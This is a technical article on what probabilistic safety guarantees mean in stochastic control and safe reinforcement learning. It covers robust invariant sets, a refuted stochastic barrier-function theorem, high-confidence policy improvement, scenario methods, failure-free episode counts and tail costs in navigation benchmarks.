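In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, any deviation from 0 grows by 20% per step without control, much as a balancing robot tips further once it starts to tip. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, the controller's push u is limited to |u| ≤ 0.5, and the disturbance w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Even when the controller can aim the next state at 0, the system leaves the safe set if |w| > 1, a deviation of five standard deviations. The chance of leaving on each step is therefore at least about 5.7 in ten million, and the chance of surviving a million steps is at most about 56%. The actual chance of surviving is lower because the controller can't always aim at 0. From x = 0.9, a full push only brings the expected next state down to 0.58, and the chance of leaving on that step is about 1.8%.

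An almost-sure constraint fails here at the first step, since any p above zero violates it. How much this matters depends on the size of p. With a standard deviation of 0.1, leaving from the centre takes a disturbance of ten standard deviations, so the survival bound has no practical effect over any realistic lifetime. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, accept that Gaussian noise generally rules out staying safe forever. They instead use a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps.

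### The equivalence theorem

Bounded disturbances leave more room, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set inside the safe set is safe forever with probability one. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, proved that nothing weaker will do. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Time runs in steps, and the next state is a continuous function of the present state and the disturbance. The controller is already part of that function.
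- The disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every step.
- That distribution fills a known compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one. "Fills" means that every neighbourhood of every point in the set has positive probability.
- The safe set is compact too.

Under these conditions, some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set.

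If the system can stay safe forever with a probability of even 0.01% from one starting state, it can do so with probability 1 from some starting state. If no starting state allows almost-sure safety, every run eventually fails with probability 1. Over an unlimited episode, a larger ε therefore doesn't help a designer who can choose the starting state.

The proof is short enough to follow in outline:

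1. Let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x. Because the safe set is compact and the dynamics are continuous, V reaches a maximum at some safe state. Call it M, and suppose it is positive.
2. V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states, counting 0 for states outside the safe set. At a state where V equals M, this is an average of numbers that never exceed M, and it comes to M. So the next state also has V = M, with probability one.
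3. A system that starts at one of these best states therefore stays among them with probability one. All of them are safe, so M = 1.
4. Suppose some allowed disturbance could still push the system out of the set of best states. That set is closed, so by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out as well. Together they have positive probability, which contradicts step 3. The set is therefore robust invariant.

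Tkachev and Abate (2012) had already proved the result of the first three steps for a broad class of random systems in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*. Wu and colleagues gave their own proof and added the fourth step, which links probability to the worst case.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if one of its conditions is not met. A system may survive a disturbance that follows a pattern where it would not survive an independent one. Without compactness, a system may have unlimited room to move ever further from danger. If its chance of an accident is 1% at the first step and halves at each step after that, the total is at most 2%, so it survives forever with probability at least 98%, even though no state is perfectly safe.

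Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns a system whose controller is fixed. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) covers all policies, including those that use memory or random choices. It assumes that the safe set and the sets of actions are compact and that the dynamics are continuous. A subset of the safe set is invariant if, at every state in it, some action keeps the system inside the subset with probability one. If there is no nonempty invariant subset, the system leaves the safe set with probability one under every policy.

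### How large a disturbance the example can take

In the one-dimensional example, let w now lie anywhere between −W and W, so that the single number W describes the disturbance set. An interval |x| ≤ a is robust invariant if the controller can bring every state in it back to within a − W of 0, leaving room for the worst disturbance. The hardest state is the edge, x = a. The controller's full push reduces 1.2a to 1.2a − 0.5, or to 0 if 1.2a is below 0.5. So the interval needs

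a ≥ W and 1.2a − 0.5 + W ≤ a.

The second condition simplifies to a ≤ 2.5 − 5W. An invariant interval exists only if W ≤ 2.5 − 5W, which means W ≤ 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417. At that threshold, the controller can only just cancel the state produced by the largest disturbance.

| W | Largest robust invariant set | Fewest steps in which the system can leave from x = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | The whole safe set | It never can |
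| 0.4 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | It never can |
| 0.45 | None | 9 |
| 0.6 | None | 3 |

At W = 0.45, the state leaves the safe set soonest when nine large disturbances in a row push it in the same direction. The first moves the state to 0.45, and the controller can only bring it back to 0.04 before the second moves it to 0.49. The eighth moves it to 0.97, and the ninth pushes it out of the safe set. If each disturbance reversed the one before, the controller would bring the state back every time and the system would stay safe forever, which is why the theorem needs independence.

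So a system without an invariant set can still satisfy an almost-sure constraint over a short enough episode. At W = 0.45, a run of eight steps from x = 0 is certain to be safe. Episodes of realistic length are too long for this to help, because small excesses grow by 20% per step. Even at W = 0.42, barely over the threshold, the state can leave the safe set within twenty steps.

The simple form of the survival bound doesn't apply at W = 0.6, because the system can't leave the safe set in a single step from the centre. Tkachev and Abate's version does apply. If the chance of lasting k steps is at most ρ < 1 from every state, then the chance of lasting n steps is at most ρ^⌊n/k⌋. If w is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, the chance of leaving within three steps is at least about 1 in 15,000 from any state and with any controller, so the chance of surviving a million steps is below one in a billion.

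However, the theorem gives no timescale. At W = 0.45 with a uniform disturbance, the system is also certain to leave eventually, but one way out, nine draws in a row within 0.005 of the maximum, has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Slower ways out are more likely but still very rare. Two systems that both have zero probability of staying safe forever can therefore stay safe for vastly different lengths of time.

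#### Starting outside the invariant set

At W = 0.4, a system that starts at x = 0.9 is not guaranteed to stay safe, but it has a decent chance. The next state lies between 0.18 and 0.98, so the system can't leave the safe set on the first step. If the disturbance is uniform, the system has a 40% probability of entering the invariant set on that step, after which it is safe forever.

Wu and colleagues turn this into a general method. They compute a robust invariant set, then look for starting states from which the system probably reaches it before leaving the safe set. One of their test systems moves in a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies its distance r from the centre by

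0.5 + (0.4 + r²)w,

where w lies between −1 and 1. The largest robust invariant set is the smaller disc with r² ≤ 0.1, a tenth of the area. But in their test w has a standard deviation of only 0.07. Even from the rim, leaving in one step takes a w above 0.36, five standard deviations out, and a typical step halves the distance. With a stated confidence, because the method relies on sampled disturbances, the starts that stay safe forever with probability of at least 80% cover 43% of the disc.

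Across nine test systems, the invariant sets covered 7% to 67% of the safe set, and the 80% regions covered 19% to 98%. An almost-sure constraint would confine the operator to the invariant sets. Very unlikely disturbances rule out much of the rest.

### A theorem about average drift

For some years, barrier functions seemed to offer control theorists a way around these limits. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and 0 at its edge. Without noise, a controller can keep the system safe by ensuring that h never falls at a rate greater than its current value. If h starts at 1, it is at least e⁻ᵗ at time t, so it never reaches 0.

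Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this to systems that move continuously in time under Gaussian noise. Let m be the average rate at which h changes, including the effect of the noise on the average. Clark's theorem, published in a journal in 2021, stated that if the controller always keeps

m ≥ −h,

then the system stays safe forever with probability one.

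*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false with a very simple counterexample. Let x be Brownian motion and let the safe set be x ≥ 0, with h = x. Brownian motion has no drift, so m = 0, which is at least −h everywhere in the safe set, and the condition holds. But Brownian motion starting from x = 1 goes negative by time 1 with probability 32%, and by time 100 with probability 92%.

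The mistake was in an induction that divided time at the moments when h crosses a fixed level, downwards and then upwards, and carried a bound from each interval to the next. That works only if the intervals eventually cover all of time. Brownian motion recrosses a level infinitely often immediately after first touching it, so all the crossing moments coincide and the induction never gets past that moment. Five later papers had used the guarantee, according to So and colleagues. Another paper, *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021), had used a condition of this kind to derive only a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, and noted that the bound becomes small over long periods.

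The error resembles treating a limit on expected cost as a limit on the cost of every run. The condition constrains the average of h but not its spread.

#### What does suffice

Clark had also proposed a second kind of barrier, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The original proof for it used the same doubtful induction, but So and colleagues proved the result in another way. Taking 1/h as this second barrier, and writing s for the strength of the noise in h, they obtained a corrected condition:

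m ≥ s²/h − h²a(h),

where a is an increasing function that is 0 at the edge. The new term s²/h makes the difference. With s = 1, the controller has to push h upwards at a rate of roughly 10 when h = 0.1 and roughly 100 when h = 0.01.

A push that grows without limit is still not enough by itself, because it also has to grow fast enough. So and colleagues worked out what happens if m/s² equals γ/hᵏ:

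- If k is below 1 and the noise doesn't fade near the edge, the system reaches the edge with positive probability. A push of 1/√h against constant noise fails in this way.
- If k is above 1, or if k = 1 and γ is at least ½, the system never reaches the edge.

Real motors have a maximum push, which corresponds to k = 0, so they can't achieve almost-sure safety under steady Gaussian noise. A digital controller also holds its push constant between decisions, and in that time Gaussian noise can carry the system across the edge however hard the controller pushes. If the noise fades near the edge, with s² shrinking in proportion to h, a constant push can be enough. A robot might come close to this if its position errors came from wheel slip and it slowed down as it approached a wall.

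### The reply that real disturbances are bounded

Gaussian noise has unbounded tails, but no gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, so an engineer can fairly object that the survival bound is an artefact of the noise model. This objection seems largely right where physics limits the disturbance. For example, the assumption that no pedestrian runs faster than 13 metres per second is unlikely to be wrong.

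But computing an invariant set requires a specific disturbance bound W, and W must be small enough for such a set to exist. In the one-dimensional example, W can't exceed 0.417. An engineer who is 99% sure that disturbances stay below 0.4 has a guarantee that holds with probability 99%, even if it is stated as holding "with probability one".

The chance of exceeding the assumed bound may also build up over time. Suppose the engineer assumes W = 0.4 and the disturbance is really Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. It exceeds 0.4 in about 1 step in 16,000. The chance of at least one such disturbance is 47% over 10,000 steps, and over a million steps it is practically certain. These figures overstate the danger, because a disturbance of 0.45 takes the state at most to 0.55, and the controller will very probably bring it back from there. However, the proof of safety no longer holds once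 a disturbance exceeds W.

A disturbance bound taken from records is weaker than one taken from physics. If W is the largest of 1,000 recorded disturbances, the next one exceeds it with probability 1 in 1,001, assuming all 1,001 come independently from the same continuous distribution. Wu and colleagues' method learns from samples how the disturbances are distributed within the set, but it takes the set itself as known, so it doesn't address this problem.

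Tkachev and Abate showed that a guarantee of permanent safety is sensitive to small changes in the system. Suppose a system starting from some state stays safe forever with probability one. If each step then carries an added chance of a jump that may land outside the safe set, the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0, however small the added chance. The same change has little effect over a fixed period: a one-in-a-billion chance of a jump per step lowers the probability of staying safe for a million steps by at most 0.1%. This is a good reason to state the guarantee for a fixed period, which Xue (2024) also recommends in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* because most real systems run for a limited time.

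An engineer can reduce the residual probability by using a stronger actuator. If the controller in the example can push with strength U, the largest tolerable W is U/1.2. Raising U from 0.5 to 0.72 allows W = 0.6, which is six standard deviations of the Gaussian disturbance. The chance that a disturbance exceeds this bound is then about two in a billion per step, or 0.2% over a million steps.

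## Guarantees learned from data: two layers of probability

A designer who learns the disturbances, or the whole behaviour of a system, from data may be unlucky with the data. A limit on the probability of a violation then comes with a second probability, that the data misled the designer. For a chance constraint the full statement is

P_data[ P_run(C > d) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability, P_run, is over future episodes of one finished policy. The outer probability, P_data, is over the data an algorithm used to produce that policy, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, if 100 companies each collect their own data and run the same algorithm, on average at least 95 of them get a policy that exceeds its budget in at most 1% of runs. The guarantee does not limit how often the remaining policies exceed their budgets.

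Only the data are random in the outer layer, a point that *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) says is commonly confused. The 95% describes how often the procedure works across random draws of the data. It is not the probability that a particular policy is safe, because a finished policy either meets the 1% limit or doesn't. The Wasserstein guarantees for chance constraints have the same two layers.

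The inner layer can be a hard, probabilistic or expected-cost constraint. Vignola and colleagues use an expected-cost constraint, and their wording is a good example to follow. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, the policy used in every training episode has an average cost of at most d. They add that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d". They also specify that the inner average is over starting states and noise, while the outer probability is over learning and model sampling.

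The 2δ comes from Boole's inequality, which adds the failure probabilities of two steps. The algorithm builds a confidence band that misses the true dynamics with probability at most δ. It also draws enough random models of the dynamics that, except with probability at most δ, at least one lies close to the truth. The policy must keep its average cost slightly below d in all the sampled models. The proof needs an initial policy known to be safe and a known bound on how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model. In a test on a small remote-controlled race car, the method improved on its initial policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout, but that version used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

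### High-confidence policy improvement

An operator often has a policy in use, a log of its episodes, and a new policy that might be better. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, showed how to test the new policy on the old log before running it. The user chooses a minimum average return, such as an estimate of the current policy's, and a δ. The procedure is:

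1. Split the log, with one fifth of the episodes for searching and four fifths for testing.
2. On the first part, search for a candidate, the policy with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
3. Reweight each episode in the second part. Multiply its return by the probability of the logged actions under the candidate, divided by their probability under the old policy.
4. From the reweighted returns, compute a lower bound on the candidate's average return that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
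5. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the operator keeps the old policy.

Suppose the old policy takes a short cut in 20% of episodes and the candidate would take it in 60%. With reweighting, each logged episode with the short cut counts as three episodes, and each of the others counts as half an episode. The reweighted average has the right expected value for the candidate, although nobody has run that policy.

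The ratios multiply across the decisions in an episode. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the old policy to take each of 600 logged actions, that episode's weight is about five trillion. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, so in practice the method suits short episodes or candidates close to the old policy.

The split matters because searching and testing on the same data would invalidate the test's error bound. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, its error rate could reach 2δ, and a real search compares thousands of policies. With separate data, the algorithm tests only one candidate on the held-out data.

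Thomas and his co-authors tried three ways of computing the bound. A concentration inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and gives a very conservative bound. Student's t-test assumes that the average return is normally distributed. The bootstrap estimates the spread by resampling the data 2,000 times. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, 900 episodes were enough to approve a better policy with the concentration inequality, and as few as 50 were enough with the bootstrap. With δ = 5%, the measured error rate was below 0.6% on that task and zero on the other two, one of which used real marketing data.

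Reweighting also fails when the candidate takes actions that the old policy never took, because the estimate leaves out their consequences. For a return scaled between 0 and 1, the estimate is then too low, which is cautious. An estimate of cost would also be too low, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

### An average in the inner layer

The procedure bounds an average return. Suppose the return is minus the cost, and the delivery robot uses policy A, which has a cost of 9 on every run. Policy C hits a person in 0.1% of runs at a cost of 5,000, so its average cost is 5. C is better on average, so more data makes the method more likely to replace A with C. This replacement satisfies the outer layer of the guarantee, even though C injures a person in one run in a thousand.

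Rare harms can also make the outer layer's stated probability wrong if the bound relies on a normal approximation. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 4, and the operator runs policy C for 1,000 episodes to test it. There is a 37% chance that none of these episodes has a collision, in which case the t-test's upper bound on the average cost is zero and the policy passes. The test's real error rate is therefore 37%, not the stated 5%.

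Hoeffding's inequality requires only a known range of costs and avoids this error, but it needs far more data. With costs between 0 and 5,000, reducing its margin to one point takes about 37 million episodes.

### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 method guards against one kind of harm, a drop in average return. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues generalised it in 2019 so that users can define the harm themselves. A Seldonian algorithm, named after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, satisfies

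P_data[ g(policy) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is the user's measure of undesirable behaviour, positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The user does not need to know g for any particular policy. The algorithm estimates it from data with the same split, candidate and safety test, and it may return no solution. A chance-constrained program, by contrast, usually takes the distribution of disturbances as known. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its test relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as a t-test's bell curve.

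One test of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, who must inject insulin before meals. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, so the constraint function g measured the increase in low blood sugar compared with the patient's existing treatment. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized it. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

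The inner layer in that study was an average, but users can make it a probability by scoring each episode 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier, with g defined so that the classifier is acceptable only if it misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to three small language models. A cost model, trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful, scores each answer. The fine-tuned model's average score must be below a threshold, which is checked with a t-test on held-out prompts. If the model fails the test, the developer can fall back on the original model. The guarantee covers only the average score, so a model that gives a terrible answer to one prompt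 in ten thousand could pass.

### Bounding the tail

For safety-critical uses, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider value at risk or CVaR more appropriate than the average. They reweight the whole distribution instead of the mean. In terms of cost, their estimate of the probability that an episode costs at most x is

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · [1 if Cᵢ ≤ x, otherwise 0],

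where wᵢ is the weight of logged episode i. They compute confidence intervals for this probability at several values of x and split δ among them. Since the probability can only rise with x, those intervals also limit it everywhere in between. The result is a band that contains the true curve with probability at least 1 − δ, and the worst curve inside the band gives a bound on the CVaR, the variance or any other summary, all at once.

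The band has to be narrow compared with α for the CVaR bound to be useful. With 10,000 episodes run under the new policy itself, without reweighting, the standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band extends about 1.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The worst curve inside it puts 1.4% of episodes at the largest possible cost, so the bound on the CVaR of the worst 1% is that largest cost. Reweighted data give a wider band, because the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with episode length.

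### Staying near the baseline

Later work on safe policy improvement mostly keeps the inner average and focuses on reducing the data required. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) aims for a new policy whose average return is, with high probability, at most a small chosen amount below the old policy's. It builds on an earlier algorithm, SPIBB, which changes the old policy only for actions that appear in the log at least a set number of times. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a formal guarantee needs a substantial amount of data for each state and action.

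*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies single decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm uses half of the data to find all the policies that do nearly as well as the best one, and abstains where they disagree. When the goal is safe improvement, the baseline decides those cases. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to neural networks that learn while acting, by keeping each update close to the current policy. In tests on Atari games, it matched or beat PPO.

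None of this changes what the inner layer measures. A baseline that hurts someone in 0.1% of runs is allowed, and a successor that hurts someone in 0.2% of runs can count as an improvement if it earns enough elsewhere.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach has a violation probability in its inner layer. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed its theory in the 2000s. The designer collects N independent samples of the uncertainty, called scenarios, and chooses the best decision that respects the limit in every one. If the problem is convex and always has a unique solution, with m numbers to choose, then

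P_data[ violation probability > ε ] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i}.

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than m violations in N trials, each with violation probability ε. The formula holds for any distribution, so the designer never has to estimate it.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer sets one number, a safety margin, and wants ε = 1% with δ = 5%. The sum then has one term, (1 − ε)^N, which falls below δ at N = 299 recorded runs. With ten numbers to set, such as a margin for each of ten streets, N rises to about 1,600, because a more flexible design can fit the recorded runs more closely without being safer on new ones. N depends much less on δ. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million, with the same ten numbers, only about doubles N.

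Wu and colleagues use scenario theory to certify permanent safety. With confidence 1 − δ over the samples, *if* their procedure accepts a set of starting states, the system stays safe from each of them with probability at least 1 − ε. Designers can easily overlook this added condition, which means that a procedure that never accepts any set also satisfies the guarantee.

Vignola and colleagues point out that the scenario approach certifies a decision only under the distribution of the scenarios. If a designer samples possible models of a robot's dynamics, the guarantee holds for most of those models but not necessarily for the real robot. They therefore draw enough models to have one close to the robot's true dynamics.

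### Counting failure-free episodes

The simplest guarantee comes from running a finished policy and counting failures. If the policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^{−np}. For p above ln(1/δ)/n, this chance is below δ. So after n failure-free episodes, the designer can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most

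ln(1/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3. The table gives the number of failure-free episodes needed for several limits.

| Limit on the failure rate | 95% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 1,400 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 138,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 13.8 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 13.8 billion |

If each delivery takes ten minutes, 30,000 episodes are about seven months of continuous driving for one robot. Three billion episodes would take one robot 57,000 years, or a fleet of a thousand 57 years. Allowing one failure raises the number of episodes needed for the 0.01% limit from 30,000 to about 47,000, and the designer must decide in advance to allow it.

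The rule makes no assumption about how the policy works, so it applies equally to a neural network and a hand-written controller. It assumes that the episodes are independent and that the conditions and the policy stay the same. Strictly speaking, a software update resets the episode count to zero unless the designer can argue that the update doesn't affect the relevant behaviour.

### How the layers add up

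An operator about to start the next episode cares about both layers together. The episode can go wrong because the data were misleading or because of ordinary bad luck under a policy that meets its limit, so

P(violation) ≤ δ + ε.

With δ = 5%, tightening ε from 0.01% to one in a million lowers the bound only from 5.01% to 5.0001%. The nested statement alone can't support a bound below 5%, because an algorithm that returns a disastrous policy for 5% of data sets and a perfect one for the rest would satisfy it. If the total matters, δ should be about as small as ε. By the table, making δ 50,000 times smaller to match ε raises the test only from 3 million episodes to 13.8 million.

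If a fixed policy fails in each episode with probability p and must complete n test episodes without failure, the chance that it passes the test and then fails in its next episode is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most about 1/(2.7n) whatever p is, because a policy that fails often will rarely pass. For n = 3 million, the bound is about one in eight million. If the operator runs the policy for another n episodes after the test, however, the chance of passing the test and later seeing at least one failure can be as high as 25%.

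Some methods bound the total directly. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious one whose safety is unknown. They cap the probability of each action under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy. They raise β from a small value, estimating the risk from reweighted safe-policy data, and keep the last value before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. Stopping at the first breach avoids choosing a β that looks safe by luck.

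Their guarantee limits the average loss over the data and the next action together, under conditions on how stable the procedure is. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, it limits the total probability of a violation, but not how that risk is spread across data sets. A total of 1% could mean that every data set leads to a policy that fails 1% of the time, or that one data set in a hundred leads to a policy that always fails.

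### Testing more than once

Most developers test, find a problem, retrain and test again. Each test has a chance of approving a bad policy, and those chances accumulate. The 2015 paper included a version of its procedure that repeats and adds each approved policy to a list. It put the probability of at least one bad approval over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ, using Boole's inequality, in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. With δ = 5% and twenty rounds, the corrected bound is 100%.

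The true figure can be nearly as bad. Suppose a developer trains twenty policies, each with a failure rate just above 0.01%, and gives each a fresh test of 30,000 episodes. Each policy has just under a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A developer who reports only the successful test would still claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01%.

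Reusing the same test episodes also biases later tests, because the result of one test influences which policy the algorithm proposes next. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh still recommended keeping the old test data, because they expected the bias to be small and the gain in data to be large. They measured low error rates, which is consistent with a small bias over a few rounds on small problems, but the formal guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy. *CSPI-MT* (2024) instead tests several candidates at once and calibrates the test to keep the overall error rate near its target.

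A developer who plans for repetition can keep the guarantee at a moderate price by splitting δ. For twenty tests at 0.25% each, the total stays within 5%, and each test needs 60,000 failure-free episodes instead of 30,000. If the number of tests is unknown, Vignola and colleagues suggest shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the same device works here. The n-th test gets

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

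and the shares add up to δ however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. To show a failure rate below 0.01%, the tenth test needs about 81,000 episodes and the hundredth about 127,000.

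## Guarantees about averages read as guarantees about every episode

Splitting δ across tests keeps the stated confidence valid, but the tests often still measure an average over episodes. A reader who learns that a policy is "safe with 95% confidence" may take this as a guarantee about the next episode.

The mistake usually starts with the word "safe", which researchers use for a policy whose average cost is within budget but most people use for a run in which nothing bad happens. Vignola and colleagues write in their abstract that their algorithm "maintains safety throughout the learning process", and later that it "maintains safety at all times" on a small race car. The cost in the car experiment is the kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle, so a car that sometimes hits the obstacle still counts as safe if it loses little enough energy on average. They define the limit as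 one on expected cost in the main text, but someone who reads only the abstract won't see that.

Müller and colleagues describe their algorithm as "approximately safe in *most* episodes". They count an episode as safe if its policy's average cost is below or close to the limit. If the limit is 25, a policy that costs 100 in a quarter of episodes and nothing in the rest meets it, so all its episodes count as safe, including those that cost 100. Experts make similar mistakes. The barrier theorem that So and colleagues refuted drew a conclusion about every run from an average rate of change.

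Nobody seems to have measured how often readers make this mistake, but the survey by Wachi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often they could. Its main table, a selection of representative work up to 2023, lists 47 algorithm entries, of which 31 limit an expected cost of some kind, four limit a joint probability and 12 impose an almost-sure limit. Of those 12, only Sauté RL and its follow-up limit the total cost of an episode, and the other ten limit the cost of each step. The imbalance is larger in the software library OmniSafe, which by the survey's count includes 11 of the expected-cost algorithms and two of the almost-sure ones.

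### What benchmarks report

Benchmark tables encourage this misreading. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) notes that the standard benchmarks compare algorithms by the average reward and average cost of the final policy. Some benchmarks add the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. The paper objects that these figures do not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones.

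One proposal is to measure how long violations last. The measure divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch of training episodes, and averages these values over batches. In one example, two paths have similar total costs, but one spends eight steps in a row in the forbidden zone and the other at most three. The measure suits harms that grow with exposure, such as overheating, but would miss a fatal collision that lasts one step.

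Measures with the same name can differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the violation rate as the fraction of steps with a positive cost, whereas *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* defines it as the fraction of training episodes that exceed the budget. If a policy takes one unsafe step in every 1,000-step episode and the budget is zero, its violation rate is 0.1% by the first definition and 100% by the second. The ADRC paper also reports the average overshoot among the episodes that exceed the budget. Multiplying this average by its violation rate gives E[max(C − d, 0)], which Moghimi and Ávila Pires constrain. The textbook recommends reporting tail metrics "if the real system fails in the tail".

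### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming followed that advice for five standard algorithms, all designed to limit average cost. They were CPO, FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO), and Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience.

The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The cost budget was 25. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs.

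| Task | Algorithm | Cost of worst tenth | Average cost | Reward | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
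| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single training run, but the next two highest, from two and three runs respectively, are about 14 times the budget.

On PointGoal1, only CPO met the limit on average cost. Its average was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Those episodes account for about three quarters of the overall average, and the other 90% averaged less than 6. A table of average costs would list this policy as safe. Its reward was also only 2.9, against about 25 for the best policies, so it barely did the task.

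In the other eight rows, even the average cost was about two to three and a half times the limit. On PointGoal1, the three policies with high rewards still had an average cost of about 40 outside their worst tenth of episodes, so their ordinary episodes were also over the limit on average. Part of the overshoot may come from the test procedure, because Tetteh and Fleming had each policy take its average action instead of sampling actions at random as it had in training.

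### Attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with one run per configuration:

- **Feasibility gating.** A network predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues reward where the prediction is good and otherwise tries only to avoid the violation.
- **Budget in the state.** The agent sees how much of its budget remains, as in Sauté RL.
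- **A multiplier driven by the tail.** The price of cost follows the CVaR of the last ten training episodes, or their average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so the CVaR version must be noisy.
- **A tail estimate for each state and action.** A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy pays a penalty on the highest ones.

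All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with a bias towards exploring promising actions. It also failed on four navigation tasks. On PointPush1, one of the four, its average cost was 20 across all episodes but 204 across the worst tenth.

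The results were different in locomotion, where a simulated body earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The budget was again 25.

| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: worst tenth | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
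| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

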